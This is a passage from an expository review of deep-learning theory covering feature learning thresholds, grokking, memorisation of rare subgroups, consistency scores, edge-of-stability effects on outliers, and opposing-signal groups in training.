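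The next stage of training depends on the number of training examples per input dimension. Above a threshold, the loss surface curves downwards along a hard direction, so gradient descent can slowly move along it. For a single hidden unit learning *z*², the threshold is about 6, so an input with 1,000 dimensions requires about 6,000 examples. The best method known needs only about 500. In experiments, starting the network from a well-chosen direction instead of a random one cut the required data about fivefold, so most of the difference comes from how gradient descent searches.

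This also offers an explanation for grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. With 17.5 examples per dimension, training loss fell first while test loss hardly moved. The network then learned the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay was longer closer to the threshold. Montanari and Wang proved where the curvature changes, but they rely on a heuristic argument and simulations to connect this to the later course of training.

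### When learned features beat fixed ones

Learning features from the data is not always worthwhile. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, trained a very wide linear network for one step and used its hidden activity as the input to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They compared the result with ridge regression on the network's hidden activity before training.

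Their inputs vary equally in all directions except one, which has extra variance γ. Let ρ measure how well that direction matches the one that determines the answer, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the answers. The best predictor with learned features is certain to beat the best one with fixed features if

$$q^2 < \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2} < q^3, \qquad q = \frac{1+\gamma\psi}{1-\psi}$$

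where ψ is the number of examples per dimension. With one example for every five dimensions, the signal ρ²/σ² must exceed 1.13 if γ is 1, but only 0.13 if γ is 10. If no direction stands out (γ = 0), or if the one that does is unrelated to the answer (ρ = 0), learned features cannot beat the best use of fixed ones.

A frequent or strong pattern in the inputs therefore helps only if it also predicts the answer. But the result covers a very limited kind of feature learning. After one step, the new features only multiply the predictions by a constant of at least 1, which partly undoes the shrinkage from the ridge penalty but also amplifies noise.

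### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Memorisation can be necessary for the best accuracy, according to a 2020 argument by Vitaly Feldman, although the stability argument makes it look like a fault. Feldman's argument applies when a large part of the data consists of rare subgroups, such as unusual kinds of chair. Many of these subgroups will appear only once in the training set, and a network that ignores that single example will probably also get later members of the subgroup wrong.

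Suppose 20 per cent of all examples come from 2,000 rare subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the training set has 10,000 examples. About 37 per cent of the subgroups, or 736, appear exactly once in training. These subgroups make up 7.4 per cent of future examples. If one example is enough to recognise a subgroup, a network that memorises their single examples gains 7.4 percentage points of test accuracy.

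It gains the same amount of training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy does not change. Chatterjee and Zielinski's theory concerns this gap, and we cannot tell from a small gap alone whether a network has failed to learn rare cases.

A single unusual example, such as an oddly labelled chair, may come from a rare subgroup or be an error, and a network cannot distinguish the two from that example alone. Memorising an error harms predictions for similar inputs, so Feldman's argument depends on there being enough real rare cases to outweigh the errors. It also assumes that the network could not have learned the right answer from features the subgroup shares with others.

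Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured memorisation by removing an example from the training set and recording how much less often the network then classified it correctly. In the four-example linear model, removing an example from the random dataset reduces the model's output for that example to zero, while removing one from the real dataset reduces it by a quarter.

### Scoring how consistent an example is

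Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, extended this idea to training sets of different sizes. An example's consistency profile is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on *n* other examples:

$$C_n(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[P\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\big]$$

Here *D* is a random training set of size *n* that excludes the example itself, and *f* is the network's prediction. The average over *n* is the example's consistency score, or C-score.

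A direct estimate for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would require training more than 2 trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues made estimation feasible by training 2,000 networks on random subsets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 90 per cent of the data, and testing each network on all the images it had not seen.

High-scoring images showed their objects in typical views, and the networks classified them correctly even after training on small subsets. Many low-scoring images were ambiguous, apparently mislabelled or unusual, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. For the lowest-scoring images, accuracy stayed low even with 90 per cent of the data and was sometimes worse than chance, because more data strengthened the general pattern, which led to the wrong answer for these images.

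The C-scores were closely related to learning speed. Images that a network learned early tended to be those that other networks could classify without having seen them. This supports the link between early learning and generalisation using two different measurements, since learning speed is measured on images in the training set and the C-score on images outside it. Two simple measures of how close an image's pixels were to those of others in its class had almost no correlation with the C-score.

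The profile can distinguish a rare but consistent example from an ambiguous one even when their scores are the same. Suppose that a subgroup has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and that one other member in the training set is enough for a correct answer. A training set of 5,000 has a 39 per cent chance of containing another member, and one of 45,000 has a 99 per cent chance. The profile of the rare example therefore rises steeply with training set size. An ambiguous image could have the same average but a flat profile, and collecting more data would help only with the rare example.

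### Four combinations of frequency and consistency

A feature is consistent if it indicates the same answer whenever it occurs, so that every example with the feature changes the feature's weight in the same way. Consistency is separate from frequency. Suppose a network chooses between two equally common classes, a feature occurs in a share *f* of the examples, and it indicates the right class in a share *c* of those. At the start of training, each example with the feature pushes the feature's weight up or down by 1. The average push over all examples is *f*(2*c* − 1), and the agreement α for this weight is *f*(2*c* − 1)².

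The table compares features that occur in 50 or 5 per cent of the examples and are right 100 or 55 per cent of the time. English past tenses, which Jiang and colleagues use to introduce their scores, include an example of each kind if we count each verb once, regardless of how often people use it.

| Feature | Example | Average push | Agreement α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, consistent | Adding "-ed", as in "kissed" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
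| Frequent, inconsistent | Verbs with "ee": "needed", but "sought" | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Rare, consistent | "Sing–sang", "ring–rang" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rare, inconsistent | "Go–went" | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The numbers for the four kinds of feature are illustrative, not measurements of English. The frequent but inconsistent feature and the rare but consistent one have the same average push, so gradient descent at first learns both at the same speed. However, their agreement differs tenfold, which affects how well they generalise. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, those in favour of the inconsistent feature outnumber those against it by 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 22. The consistent feature has the same average margin, but a standard deviation of only 7. About one sample in a hundred would give the inconsistent feature the wrong sign, while no sample could do so for the consistent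 one.

The network can learn to predict the correct answer with full confidence from the rare, consistent feature. It can only learn from the frequent, inconsistent feature that one class is slightly more likely, and the remaining corrections cancel.

The best evidence that frequent, consistent features help networks generalise comes from photographs that networks learn early. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one network only on these photographs and another only on photographs that networks learn late, then tested both on other early-learned photographs. The first network reached 71 per cent accuracy and the second reached 17 per cent. The late-learned photographs mostly lack the features that the early-learned ones share.

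### Rare groups that agree and rare groups that do not

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) kept a group's frequency constant and changed its consistency. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 small images, including 50 outliers they had shifted far from their class average. In one version, they shifted the outliers along the line between the two class averages. In the other, they shifted each outlier equally far in a random direction perpendicular to that line.

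The experiment concerns the edge of stability, where the learning rate is almost too large for the curvature of the loss. Along a direction of curvature *h*, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η*h*. When η is 0.01 and *h* is 200, this factor is −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum. Kwag and colleagues either continued training at this point or halved the learning rate.

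When the outliers shared a direction, staying at the edge reduced their loss faster, while typical images improved more slowly. With random directions, their influence on the steepest direction fell to about a tenth, and most of this advantage disappeared. A group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the data can therefore influence training strongly if its members share a direction, but being unusual is not enough by itself.

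The higher learning rate also benefited a group of 50 mislabelled images, so the benefit does not always go to useful examples. With cross-entropy loss, this was the only group that benefited, because the network soon classified the correctly labelled outliers confidently and their gradients shrank. The effect was weaker in tasks with more classes.

### Groups whose gradients oppose each other

Inconsistent features still affect training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for the training images whose loss changed most in a single step. They found pairs of small groups that share a striking feature but have different labels. For example, most images with a bright blue sky show planes, but some show birds. When a training step raises the predicted probability of "plane" for every image with such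 a sky, the loss falls for the planes and rises for the rest.

Suppose 60 per cent of the images with sky show planes. Until the network can recognise the objects, it minimises its loss by giving "plane" a probability of 0.6 whenever it detects sky, where the gradients from the plane images and the other sky images cancel. If a step is too large and raises the probability to 0.9, the loss on the plane images falls from 0.51 to 0.11, while the loss on the other sky images rises from 0.92 to 2.30. If images with sky make up 5 per cent of the data, the overall loss rises by only 0.016, so the disturbance is easy to miss.

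In Rosenfeld and Risteski's networks, the balance broke down as training continued. Learning better features also made the network more sensitive to sky, and its predictions began to swing from step to step. The loss on the two groups alternated between high and low by growing amounts until the overall loss spiked. The network then either relied less on sky or jumped to a different solution. On an image of plain sky colour, a network's predictions first settled and then swung in this way.

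They found the same pattern in several image networks and in a language model. In text, a colon often comes before either the word "the" or a new line, so the two kinds of example pull the prediction in opposite directions. They picked out the groups by eye and have no formal definition of an opposing signal. They conjecture that such groups cause the edge of stability. The evidence supports this conjecture but does not prove it.

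Sky behaves differently from "yellow" in the Rumelhart network, where the corrections cancelled out until the network could tell the items apart. Sky affects the network's output much more, so a small error in the balance produces large gradients in both groups.

### Repetition and rare facts in language models

Language models have to learn both rare rules and rare facts, but only rules allow one example to help with another. Huang and colleagues invented a comparison task that was rare but consistent. Each pair of tokens provided evidence about two hidden values that also determined the answers for many other pairs, so larger models could answer for pairs they had not seen.

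An invented person's birthplace can't be inferred from other biographies, so a model can learn it only from repeated exposure. Feldman's argument assumes that a network has enough capacity to store every rare case in its training data. Trying to cover more rare facts can cause a small model to learn fewer of them, as Gu and colleagues found with their invented biographies.

Gradient agreement in language models is hard to measure because a single example's gradient is very noisy. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) makes 35 datasets by presenting questions from existing tests in different answer formats, and compares the gradients of 64 examples from each. To correct for the noise, it divides the average cosine between two datasets by √(*c*₁*c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average cosines within each. If the cosine between two datasets is 0.03 and the cosines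 within them are 0.09 and 0.04, the corrected value is 0.03/0.06 = 0.5. Two tasks can therefore require similar weight changes even when the gradients of their individual examples seem almost unrelated.
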